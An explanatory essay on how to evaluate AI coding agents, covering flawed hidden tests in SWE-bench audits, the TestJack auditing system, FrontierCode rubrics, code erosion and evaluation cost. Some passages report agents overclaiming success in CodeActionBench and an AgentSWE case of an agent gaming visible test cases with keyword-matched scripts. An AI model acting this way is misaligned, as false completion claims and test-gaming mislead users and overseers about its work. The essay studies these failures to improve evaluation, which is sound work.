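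Experts also disagree about larger questions. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) describes a patch to the Qt software toolkit that one reviewer approved and another blocked because it covered too little. The reviewers argued for five days without agreeing, and the contributor eventually abandoned the patch and submitted nothing further to that project. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of that year's papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues cite this disagreement in explaining why they did not rely on ordinary conference reviews.

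Rejections in everyday projects are even harder to interpret. Projects rejected 46% of the 3,225 bug fixes by four coding agents in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), but the rejected fixes were not necessarily faulty. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 353 rejected pull requests by agents. It attributes only 36% of the rejections to a visible failure by the agent and 31% to the project's workflow, and finds no visible reason for the other 33%. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), some reviewers rejected work because they distrusted AI-generated code. METR's design avoids much of this ambiguity by hiding the author from reviewers and asking them for a reason.

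Maintainers' approval can be just as misleading. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 changes that agents wrote to make software faster and maintainers merged. When the researchers timed them, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. It is hard to judge a patch's speed by reading it, and timing these changes before merging would have revealed the failures that the maintainers missed.

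Experts in a field can also overlook faults in the code, because many never open it. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers of data-analysis projects found errors that the human reviewers had not raised. In some projects, the data was in reverse chronological order, and in others the code assumed 365 trading days a year when markets open on about 252. One scientist in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) said of a similar finding that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to discover it, and that if the finding was right, the paper's core data was wrong.

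## How can hidden tests check the requirements and not one particular solution?

Expert review is slow and expensive, so most coding benchmarks grade agents with hidden tests. Like reviewers, these tests can be wrong in two ways. Faulty work passes when no test checks the requirement it misses, and correct work fails when a test checks for a detail that the task didn't require.

One set of tests can both reject correct code and accept incorrect code. Suppose a benchmark grades the invoice export with two hidden tests. The first requires the file name `acme-invoices.csv`, so it rejects `invoices-acme.csv`, although the request only asked for a name that contains the account name. The second exports an account with three invoices and counts the rows, so it accepts code that stops after 50 invoices.

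Benchmark builders usually confirm that their tests fail on the original code and pass on a reference solution. According to *SWEPatchTest* (2026), tests can pass this check even if they miss a requirement or check for details the task didn't request. The reference solution passes in both cases because it meets the untested requirements and happens to include the unrequested details.

A hidden test can reject a valid fix, as happened in a task from the web framework Django. A date field crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, and the bug report didn't specify what the field should return instead. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) explains that the reference solution returns the text `0-0-0` and the hidden test accepts nothing else. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. In *Repository-Grounded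 Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), 13 of 15 submitted patches added the missing error type to the field's existing error handler, which returns those values.

Yao and colleagues describe a false acceptance in Navidrome, a music server. The task was to store the paths of all image files for each album, but the hidden test checked only that a folder scan found `cover.jpg`. A patch by GPT-5.6 Sol passed without creating the database column for the paths, so the program could not save them.

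### Why correcting one error can worsen the other

Let s be the share of patches that are correct, r the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and a the share of faulty patches that they accept. A benchmark then reports:

score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 patches are correct, and the tests reject 20% of the correct ones and accept 30% of the faulty ones. The tests then wrongly reject 120 patches and wrongly accept another 120. The resulting score of 60% matches the true share of correct patches, even though the tests misjudged 240 of the 1,000.

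If better tests accept only 10% of the faulty patches, the score falls to 52%, which is further from the true value because the two errors no longer cancel.

Stricter tests can also reject more correct solutions. An easy way to write more tests is to run the reference solution and record its outputs, but those outputs include choices that the request left open, such as the wording of an error message. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) warn that a task becomes harder or even impossible when only the reference solution can pass its tests. If the new tests in the example also raised the share of correct patches rejected to 30%, the score would fall to 46%.

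Loosening tests has the opposite risk of accepting faulty patches, which Aggarwal and Hu measured. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen tests that looked too strict, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. They also made the model loosen tests that had seemed fair, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Many of these were probably faulty, so some of the 61% probably were too.

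A third option is to leave the tests unchanged and add the missing details to the request. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this changes the task. It is fair to grade an agent on fractions of a cent if the request mentions them, but the benchmark then no longer measures whether the agent would have found out about them itself.

### What did the audits of SWE-bench find?

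Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue that developers resolved in a pull request, and the hidden tests come from the same pull request. The developers wrote those tests to confirm their particular change, so the tests are prone to rejecting other solutions.

For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, a user reported that a scikit-learn function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required a warning with wording that scikit-learn's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

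The review removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other problems, so at least 31% must have had both an underspecified description and tests that might be too strict. To be cautious, the review used the most severe of three developers' ratings for each task, which inflates the percentages. If each developer wrongly flagged one sound task in ten, about 27% of sound tasks would be flagged.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from 500 tasks that passed this review. The developers rated every task for overly strict tests, but they could report overly weak tests only in a free-form comment. The review was therefore better suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept incorrect ones.

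It still missed many overly strict tests. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests enforced one way of writing the solution. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned.
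- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to those 138 tasks, which models often failed. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500, and the share would be higher if any of the other 362 had similar problems. Brand and Denain had earlier checked 40 of the tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, and estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark was invalid.

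OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. After further review, agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731). In a separate review, engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The problems included both kinds of test error and missing or misleading instructions.

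Aggarwal and Hu checked every task in both benchmarks, but only for overly strict tests. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the hidden tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models flagged it. Among tasks classified from earlier evidence, this method flagged 89% of those known to be too strict and 4% of those thought to be fair. The share of fair tasks wrongly flagged may be higher across the full benchmarks, because the fair tasks in this comparison were ones that at least 90% of the leading submissions had solved.

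| Study | Tasks covered by the percentage | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 annotation | 1,699 random tasks from the original SWE-bench | 38.3% underspecified, 61.1% with tests that may reject valid solutions |
| February 2026 audit | 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% with serious problems |
| July 2026 audit | All 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks, 286 of them reviewed closely | 27.4% or 34.1% broken, depending on the reviewers |
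| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 23% with overly strict tests |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks | 35% with overly strict tests |

### How TestJack finds untested requirements

Whereas these audits evaluate tasks, Yao and colleagues' TestJack system evaluates individual solutions that have already passed the official tests. It looks for behaviour that the request requires and the reference solution provides, but that no official test checks. A model writing new tests from the request alone may get the expected result wrong, while tests based only on the reference solution would turn its arbitrary choices into requirements. TestJack therefore takes the requirement from the request and uses the reference solution to confirm the expected result.

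An auditing agent, which runs on GPT-5.5, works in five steps:

1. It sets up three copies of the project: one with the agent's solution, one with the reference solution and one with neither. Any official test that passes on the unchanged copy reveals nothing about the solution.
2. It splits the request into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover.
3. It looks for likely faults in the solution, such as code that no official test runs or answers written directly into the program.
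4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the agent's solution and pass on the reference solution.
5. It reports what is wrong, which part of the request demands otherwise and why the official tests missed it.

A second agent then reviews the new tests and rejects any that demand something the request does not require. TestJack overturns a pass if the solution fails at least one of the remaining tests.

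In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the program had to move users' notes from one record to another and count those it couldn't move because of a conflict. The official test contained only one conflict, so a patch by GPT-5.6 Sol passed even though it reported one failure however many conflicts there were. The request mentioned "one failure", which might excuse the fixed number, but another new test showed that the patch also left behind notes that had no conflict. The reference solution passed both new tests.

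### Was the requirement clear enough?

TestJack treats a requirement as explicit if the auditing agent can quote the part of the request that states it. A solution that violates an explicit requirement no longer counts as passing, even if every model made the same mistake.

Yao and colleagues use many agents' attempts as evidence of whether a reader could have inferred an implicit requirement. They consider only models with at least one attempt that passed the official tests. They count a model as skipping the requirement if most of its passing attempts fail the new test for that requirement. If at most half of these models skip the requirement, it counts as clear, and solutions that fail its test no longer count as passing. If more than half skip it, Yao and colleagues attribute the failures to the request, and the solutions still count as passing.

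For example, if two of six models skip a requirement, ρ is 0.33 and the failures count. If four skip it, ρ is 0.67 and the failures don't count. Counting models instead of attempts keeps one model with hundreds of runs from determining the result.

The rule works well in a task where a monitoring tool declares a website recovered after two successful checks in a row. The request did not specify whether the recovery report should show the counter at 2 or already reset to 0. The reference solution reports 0, but all seven passing attempts reported 2. Both values are reasonable, so failing those attempts would have penalised a harmless choice. By the same rule, 29 of the 113 requests in DeepSWE, a benchmark with newly written tasks, had at least one ambiguous requirement.

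But the rule can also excuse the mistakes that are hardest for agents to notice. If four of six models reused the invoice page's display function and rounded the amounts, the requirement for full precision would count as ambiguous, although any accountant would insist on it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may share a misreading, or may skip a clear requirement because training never rewarded untested behaviour. Adding new models can also change which requirements count as ambiguous, even though the request stays the same. Asking domain experts to classify the requirements before they see any attempts would avoid both problems.

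### How the scores changed

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing attempts and overturned 1,545 (34.4%). This lowered the success rate across all 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passes overturned | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
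| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 70% of the attempts. DeepSWE uses hand-written tests that are meant to accept any working implementation. Its high rate of overturned passes is consistent with the trade-off between the two errors, since tests that accept more implementations may also check less. DeepSWE's tasks are also larger than the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, so each one has more requirements that an agent can miss.

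Yao and colleagues' SWE-bench Pro result suggests that OpenAI undercounted weak tests. They overturned 219 passes, with at most two attempts per task, so the tests for at least 110 tasks (15%) had accepted faulty work. OpenAI identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks when its engineers reviewed them, and in 4.1% in its agent-based review. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figures leave out tasks where weak tests were a lesser problem.

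TestJack can only lower scores, because it never examines attempts that failed. Yao and colleagues assume that the official tests require nothing beyond the request, but OpenAI's audits contradict this. On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about six points. Counting the patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would raise the score of each of the 30 leading submissions by roughly 7 to 12 points. The two studies graded different submissions, so their corrections can't simply be added together, but both errors appear large enough to affect a ranking.

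TestJack also depends on the reference solution being right. If that solution breaks a requirement, TestJack discards any valid test for it.

On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper method. First, a model wrote extra tests before seeing any attempts, but these caught only 13.4% of the solutions the full audit had overturned. The researchers then audited up to three attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. This raised the share to 72.4%, at 15.4% of the full audit's cost. Many faults were therefore hard to anticipate without seeing how an agent had solved the task. However, the full audit also rejected only about half of the solutions that the cheaper method rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute most of that disagreement to ambiguous requests.

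### Taking the instruction and the tests from one source

In Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues try to prevent both errors when they build the benchmark. They start from material that already defines the correct behaviour, give or cite it to the agent, and, wherever possible, build the hidden tests from it.

| Source | What the agent has to do | How the hidden tests use the source |
|---|---|---|
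| A standard or language specification | Update an interpreter from Lua 5.3 to Lua 5.4 | Run the official Lua 5.4 tests and compare results with those of the official interpreter |
| A project's documentation and release notes | Add the features of the next release to a database engine | Compare its outputs with those of unmodified SQLite |
| An existing program | Move a web application to a newer version of the Rails framework | Replay recorded requests and compare the responses with the original ones |

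Hidden tests can check the requirements by using the software only from outside, through its commands, network messages or files. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a test that did not do this. Users of a program had noticed that its help text left out an option. The test for the fix called an internal function and required it to return the help text, as the reference solution did. A model reviewing the test wrote a correct fix that added the option to the text the function already printed, but the fix scored zero because the function did not return the text. A test that ran the help command and searched its output for the option would have accepted both solutions.

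A few of Multi-step SWE's checks inspect the source code, but only for rules that the instruction states, such as the required programming language. Many steps include public checks, so the agent can check its understanding of the instruction before it is graded on different cases. Engineers reviewed every task twice, and in the second review they checked that each graded behaviour appears in the instruction or follows from the source.

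Hidden tests run code that the agent wrote, so the test setup must also prevent that code from reading the expected answers or changing its own score.

Zeng and colleagues concede that some tests may still miss a behaviour or wrongly reject one. To measure how much their method helps, independent auditors could run TestJack on the steps that passed and have experts review the failed steps for demands that the source doesn't support.

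### Comparison testing

Several of these tests use comparison testing, also called differential testing. It runs two programs on the same input and checks whether their outputs match, so nobody has to work out the correct output by hand.

Suppose an agent has written a database engine that is meant to behave like SQLite. The hidden tests send the same queries to both:

| Query | Unmodified SQLite | The agent's engine | Match |
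|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT 6 / 2` | 3 | 3 | yes |
| `SELECT 7 / 2` | 3 | 3.5 | no |
| `SELECT 1 / 0` | an empty value (NULL) | an error | no |

SQLite drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. The comparison exposes the mistake even if the agent's own tests expect 3.5.

Comparison can also reject correct solutions. If a query asks for all customers without specifying an order, the two engines may return the same names in different orders. Both answers are correct, but a line-by-line comparison would fail the agent. The test should sort the names first or use only queries that specify an order. Someone still has to decide which differences matter. In Multi-step SWE, the instruction states which outputs must match the reference.

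Tests that compare a new program with an older one can enforce requirements that nobody has written down. In one migration task, GPT-6 Astra failed a step because it upgraded a component without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. Another agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the change. But the old program's bugs also become expected behaviour unless someone lists them as exceptions. Zeng and colleagues adjust their recordings for changes documented in the instruction.

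### When there is no outside source

Multi-step SWE's tasks follow public standards, releases or existing programs, but ordinary requests often have no such reference. For example, no standard defines how one company's invoice export should work, and there is no earlier version of the export to compare it with. The on-screen invoice list is a misleading reference because it has a page limit and rounds numbers. Comparing the application with an older version can show that the rest of it still works, but not that a new feature does what its users need.

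Even then, evaluators can usually test part of the work, for example by checking the exported total against the company's accounts. For the rest, someone who knows the company can write down the requirements before any agent starts. Test writers can then try their tests on several different correct solutions and several faulty ones. If two correct solutions produce different results, the tests should accept both.

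This still requires someone to decide which solutions are correct. *SWEPatchTest* counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, so any errors in those tests carry over to its results. Completion is least well defined when experts disagree about whether a solution is acceptable, as can happen with a new design, a research question or a request for clearer documentation. A hidden test for such work would have to be based on one expert's answer.

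## What should an evaluation score besides passing tests?

Two agents with the same score on hidden tests can leave their users with very different amounts of work. One may report which tasks it couldn't finish while the other reports everything as done, or one may write code that is much harder to extend. An evaluation can capture these differences by also measuring how many of an expert's requirements the work meets, how accurate the agent's claims are, how easy the code is to change later, and how much work a person must do to finish the job.

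### Rubrics written by maintainers

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader applies one by one. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, takes its criteria from open-source maintainers. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what a change must do before they would merge it.

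Programs and language models then apply the criteria:

| What the criterion covers | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Required behaviour | Runs hidden tests, which a model may first adapt to the names or wording the agent chose |
| Existing behaviour, build and style | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
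| Scope | Checks which files changed and by how much |
| Code quality | Has a language model read the changes and score them |

The check on the agent's own tests catches tests that always pass, but it can't catch tests based on a misreading of the task. If the agent in the invoice example writes a test that expects invoices in order of payment, the test would meet the criterion because it fails on the original code, which has no export.

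Some criteria are blockers, which the work must meet to score anything. Let xᵢ be 1 if the work meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be the weight of that criterion. Then:

score = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ if the work meets every blocker, and 0 otherwise.

The invoice export met six of eight requirements, missing full precision and complete export. With equal weights and no blockers, it would score 75%. If either missed requirement were a blocker, it would score zero. The choice of blockers can therefore matter much more than the weights.

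Maintainers and users can disagree about whether work is finished. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same today, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line. One of the task's blockers rules this out. This is reasonable for a project that expects to change its logging, but someone who only needs the current output might consider the work finished.

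### What happens to scores when the rubric covers unstated requirements?

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, at 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, scores in the later version 1.1 are averages of five runs, and a run gets a zero if the agent used the internet unfairly, such as by looking up the solution.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) puts more weight on criteria for what it calls thoroughness. These cover behaviour that the request doesn't state but that an agent can infer from it and the existing code. For example, a user might report a bug that also exists in a parallel part of the code. A patch that fixes only the reported instance fails the criterion.

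| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

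The gap between the best and worst of these eight models grew from about 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. But the new version also has tasks from more projects, larger changes and 43% more blockers, so the wider gap doesn't establish that the leading models are much better at inferring what users leave out. Scoring the thoroughness criteria separately would isolate their effect.

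### Do the graders agree with experts?

Lu and colleagues tested each rubric against its author's judgement before using it. The rubric's author tried to earn a passing score with a deliberately incomplete solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference to see whether the rubric rejected it. The author also wrote four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. Cognition's researchers reviewed every task.

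These steps should remove many faults, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often the finished graders agree with maintainers about agents' patches. They claim an 81% improvement in accuracy, but they describe it in one place as a lower rate of false positives (faulty work that the grader accepts) than SWE-bench Pro's, and in another as a reduction in both false positives and false negatives (good work that the grader rejects) compared with other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check which description is right, because Cognition keeps the tasks private.

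An evaluator can measure agreement by having experts grade some of the same patches without seeing the automatic verdicts. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly refined the AI models it used to look for cheating in records of agents' work. It started with models that flagged too much, checked the flagged cases by hand, and tightened the criteria. A person can quickly dismiss a false alarm but may never see a case the model missed.

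A model that only reads code may also be a poor judge of whether the code works. In AgentSWE, coding agents build or improve other agents, and a model judge uses a rubric to score what the delivered software does on new cases. For the 50 deliveries built from scratch, Wang and colleagues also had the judge score the source code. Excluding the weakest model's deliveries, the code scores averaged 44.2 out of 100 for deliveries that scored zero in use and 45.8 for those that scored above zero, so they were almost useless for telling the two groups apart.

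Some tasks don't produce a program to test. For Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, engineers wrote 124 deliberately underspecified questions about how large software projects work, such as what a mail server does when the receiving server never responds. The agent has to run and trace the software to answer, and its explanation is graded against a rubric. The top models got full marks on about 30% of the questions.

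### How can an evaluation score completion claims?

The simplest method is to record the agent's claim of success separately from the actual result. *CodeActionBench* does this on its 25 robot-control tasks. The agent ends a run by calling the function `done` with a written report and a yes-or-no claim of success. A hidden program then checks whether the task succeeded, usually from the objects' final positions.

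The benchmark distinguishes an overclaim (claiming success after a failure), an underclaim (claiming failure after a success) and a missing claim. Three pairings of model and harness had these results in 75 attempts each:

| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Overclaims | 3 | 13 | 11 |
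| Underclaims | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing claims | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Failures reported as successes | 15% | 34% | 27% |
| Success claims that were false | 5% | 27% | 27% |

Claude Opus 5's success claims were false just as often in Claude Code as in the other harness. It reported a smaller share of its failures as successes in Claude Code, but that doesn't show it was more honest there. The difference comes from runs that ended without a claim, all of which reached a limit on tool calls or time before the agent could give its verdict.

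In a more extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 never claimed to be done in 70 of its 75 attempts, 69 of them because a limit ended the run. It could therefore have overclaimed at most five times, which is almost no evidence about its judgement.

The main weakness of scoring claims is that an agent can avoid overclaims by saying nothing or by calling all its work unfinished, so an evaluation needs to report underclaims and missing claims too. A yes-or-no field also can't record a useful partial claim, such as "the export works, but I haven't tried it on a large account". For ordinary coding tasks, a grader would have to compare the agent's final report with the list of requirements and note which unmet requirements the agent disclosed.

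### Two agents that each complete half their tasks

In an invented evaluation of 100 tasks, agent A claims completion on 80, of which 45 meet every requirement. It names gaps in the other 20, of which 5 actually meet every requirement. Agent B completes the same number of tasks but claims completion less often:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims completion, and the work is complete | 45 | 45 |
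| Claims completion, but the work is incomplete | 35 | 5 |
| Names gaps, and the work is incomplete | 15 | 45 |
| Names gaps, but the work is complete | 5 | 5 |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Completion claims that are true | 56% | 90% |
| Failures reported as finished | 70% | 10% |

A test score would rank these agents equally. To compare how much of the user's time they take, suppose that checking a task takes half an hour and reliably reveals any fault, and that fixing a known fault takes another half hour. Suppose also that a fault the user discovers only after relying on the work takes up three hours.

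If the user trusts completion claims and checks only the tasks with named gaps, agent A costs:

35 × 3 + 20 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.5 = 122.5 hours.

Agent B costs:

5 × 3 + 50 × 0.5 + 45 × 0.5 = 62.5 hours.

Checking all 100 tasks takes 75 hours with either agent. The user of agent A should therefore check everything, while the user of agent B saves 12.5 hours by trusting its claims.

This advantage depends on the cost of a hidden fault. Let q be the share of completion claims that are false, h the cost of a hidden fault, v the cost of a check and f the cost of fixing a known fault. Trusting the claims is cheaper if:

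q(h − f) < v.

For agent A, this holds only if a hidden fault takes less than about 1.6 hours to deal with, and for agent B the limit is 5.5 hours. If the work is a payroll system and one hidden fault could take days to deal with, the user has to check everything anyway. Under these assumptions, the two agents are then equally useful, though a report that names the gap should also make checking faster.

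### What happens when the requirements change?

Code can meet every current requirement and still be hard to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this by making agents build on their own earlier work. It has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps ask it to handle other programming languages, search by code structure and apply automatic fixes. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout its first version has to rewrite much of it.

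The agent starts each step in a new conversation, with only the new specification and its existing code. The specification describes the program's required external behavior and leaves the internal design to the agent. The tests are hidden and include those from all earlier steps.

GPT-5.5 performed best of the 15 models, but it passed every test on only 14.8% of steps, and no model solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of steps when tests from earlier steps were excluded, and 66.8% when only the core tests counted. Core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or shows. So GPT-5.5 usually provided the main function but often missed less obvious cases or broke earlier work.

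Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. They define a function's complexity mass as:

mass = CC × √(lines of code),

where CC, or cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function and rises with each decision. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200, and the small ones have a combined mass of 200, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function and brings it to a CC of 30 and 144 lines, its mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 64%. Putting the feature in new small functions would have lowered erosion.

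Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps, partly by repeating nearly identical code for each of seven options. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5% of attempts. The average cost of a step more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem.

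For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Average erosion was 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, though by less than in the agents' code. This difference in how fast erosion rose is harder to interpret than the difference in averages, because each benchmark step adds a whole feature, while a sampled change to a project may be tiny.

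The main weakness of these measures is that they only indirectly show how hard the code is to change. An agent could lower erosion to zero by splitting every large function into pieces with a CC of 10, even if the result were harder to follow. When the instructions listed wasteful patterns to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps it passed in full also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A more direct test would give each agent's finished code to the same second agent, with the same new requirement, and compare how often it succeeds and at what cost.

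### How much work is left for a person?

For many users, the most important measure is how long a person needs to make the work usable. For the 15 submissions in its 2025 study, METR estimated this at 42 minutes on average, compared with 78 minutes for the original developers to do the work. The four submissions that passed the tests still needed 26 minutes on average, which implies about 48 minutes for the other 11.

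On these figures, the agent saved a developer at most 36 minutes per task. If the developer needs 40 minutes to read the code and find what is wrong, the saving is gone. METR suspects that such unfinished work helps explain why AI tools slowed experienced developers in an earlier trial.

But these times are rough guesses about an old model. A stronger study would time people as they finish an agent's work, including the time they spend looking for faults, and compare them with people who start the same tasks from nothing. The main difficulty is that people work at different speeds. A maintainer may repair in ten minutes what takes a newcomer a day, so the study would need either many participants or a mix of both kinds of work for each one.

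### A practical design

An evaluation of ordinary coding requests could combine these measures as follows:

1. An expert writes down every requirement before any agent runs, marks the blockers, and notes whether an agent could learn each one from the request, from the project, or only by asking.
2. Someone writes the request in everyday language and leaves out some of the requirements.
3. Each agent attempts every task several times. A simulated user answers questions from the expert's list, but only when asked.
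4. The harness saves the trajectory, the final report and the agent's own tests.
5. Hidden checks grade the finished work, and a grader compares the final report with the results.
6. Experts review a sample without knowing who wrote it, and record how long each piece takes to finish.
7. On some tasks, a new requirement follows, and the agent has to build on its own code.

Graders can use the notes from the first step to keep the grading fair. In the invoice example, an agent can find the limit of 50 invoices by reading the function it reuses, so missing it is a fault. If the user is the only one who knows that amounts need more than two decimals, the agent should get credit for asking, or for stating in its report that it rounded the amounts.

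Saving the agent's tests without scoring them avoids rewarding tests written for show, and the saved tests can still help explain why the agent missed a fault. If one fails on a correct reference program, the agent may have misread a requirement. If all of them pass on both the reference and the faulty program, they were probably too narrow. FrontierCode does score the agent's tests, because its maintainers expect them as part of a contribution. That is compatible with this design as long as the tests count only as part of the work, not as evidence that the rest is correct.

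The sample for expert review should include work that failed the hidden checks, because those checks make both kinds of error. Suppose 300 of 500 submissions pass. Experts review 50 of the passes and reject 10, and review 50 of the failures and accept 5. The estimated number of correct submissions is then:

300 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.1 = 260.

The success rate is 52%, not 60%. An evaluation can check how strict its reviewers are by adding some accepted human work to the sample, as METR did with its maintainers.

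### How many runs and how many tasks?

A single run per task can be badly misleading. In AgentSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol tried three times under the same conditions to add a feature to a tutoring agent, and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. With repeated runs, an evaluator can also calculate Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

But repetition can't make up for having too few tasks. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of success on task i, the variance of its average score over n tasks with k runs each is:

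(Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / k) / n.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. With one run on each of 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points. Running each task five times reduces it only to about 8 points, while running 500 different tasks once each reduces it to about 4 points. Repeated runs help more in a comparison of two agents on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty partly cancel.

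### What would it cost?

Expert time is by far the largest expense. At FrontierCode's 40 hours per task, 100 tasks take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing 100 submissions at 45 minutes each adds 75 hours. Computing can be much cheaper. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $1.51 per step in SlopCodeBench, so 500 runs of that size would cost about $755, though longer tasks could cost many times more.

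A company can save much of the expert time by building a benchmark from work it has already done. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a benchmark made from 65 changes that the data company's engineers had reviewed and merged. The tests that came with each change serve as hidden tests. A model narrowed down thousands of candidates, scripts handled most of the preparation, and the original engineers validated tasks where they could. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a run in Snowflake's own harness cost $0.24.

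In Snowflake's benchmark, agents passed 80% of runs on changes in Java alone but only 55% on changes that spanned Java and C++, which the company could not have learned about its own code from a public benchmark. But the best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three tries, which leaves little room to tell strong agents apart by test results. Reusing old tests also brings back their flaws, so Snowflake would still need experts to list the requirements those tests leave out. And because Snowflake builds one of the agents it compares, an outside reviewer would make the results more convincing.

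### What if models learn the rubric?

Once a rubric influences which models developers release or how they train them, scores can rise without the work getting better. AgentSWE shows this on a small scale. In its improvement tasks, coding agents could test their changes on visible cases before delivery. The versions they chose gained an average of 13.1 points on those cases but only 1.8 on new ones. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version gained 59.4 points on the visible cases by recognising keywords from their categories and following a prepared script for each. On new cases, it scored 15.1 points lower than the original version.

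Keeping the tasks secret, as Cognition does, helps, but developers who can submit many versions of a model can still pick the one that scores best. An evaluator can limit the number of submissions, replace some tasks in every round and keep a second set of tasks whose scores it never shares with developers.

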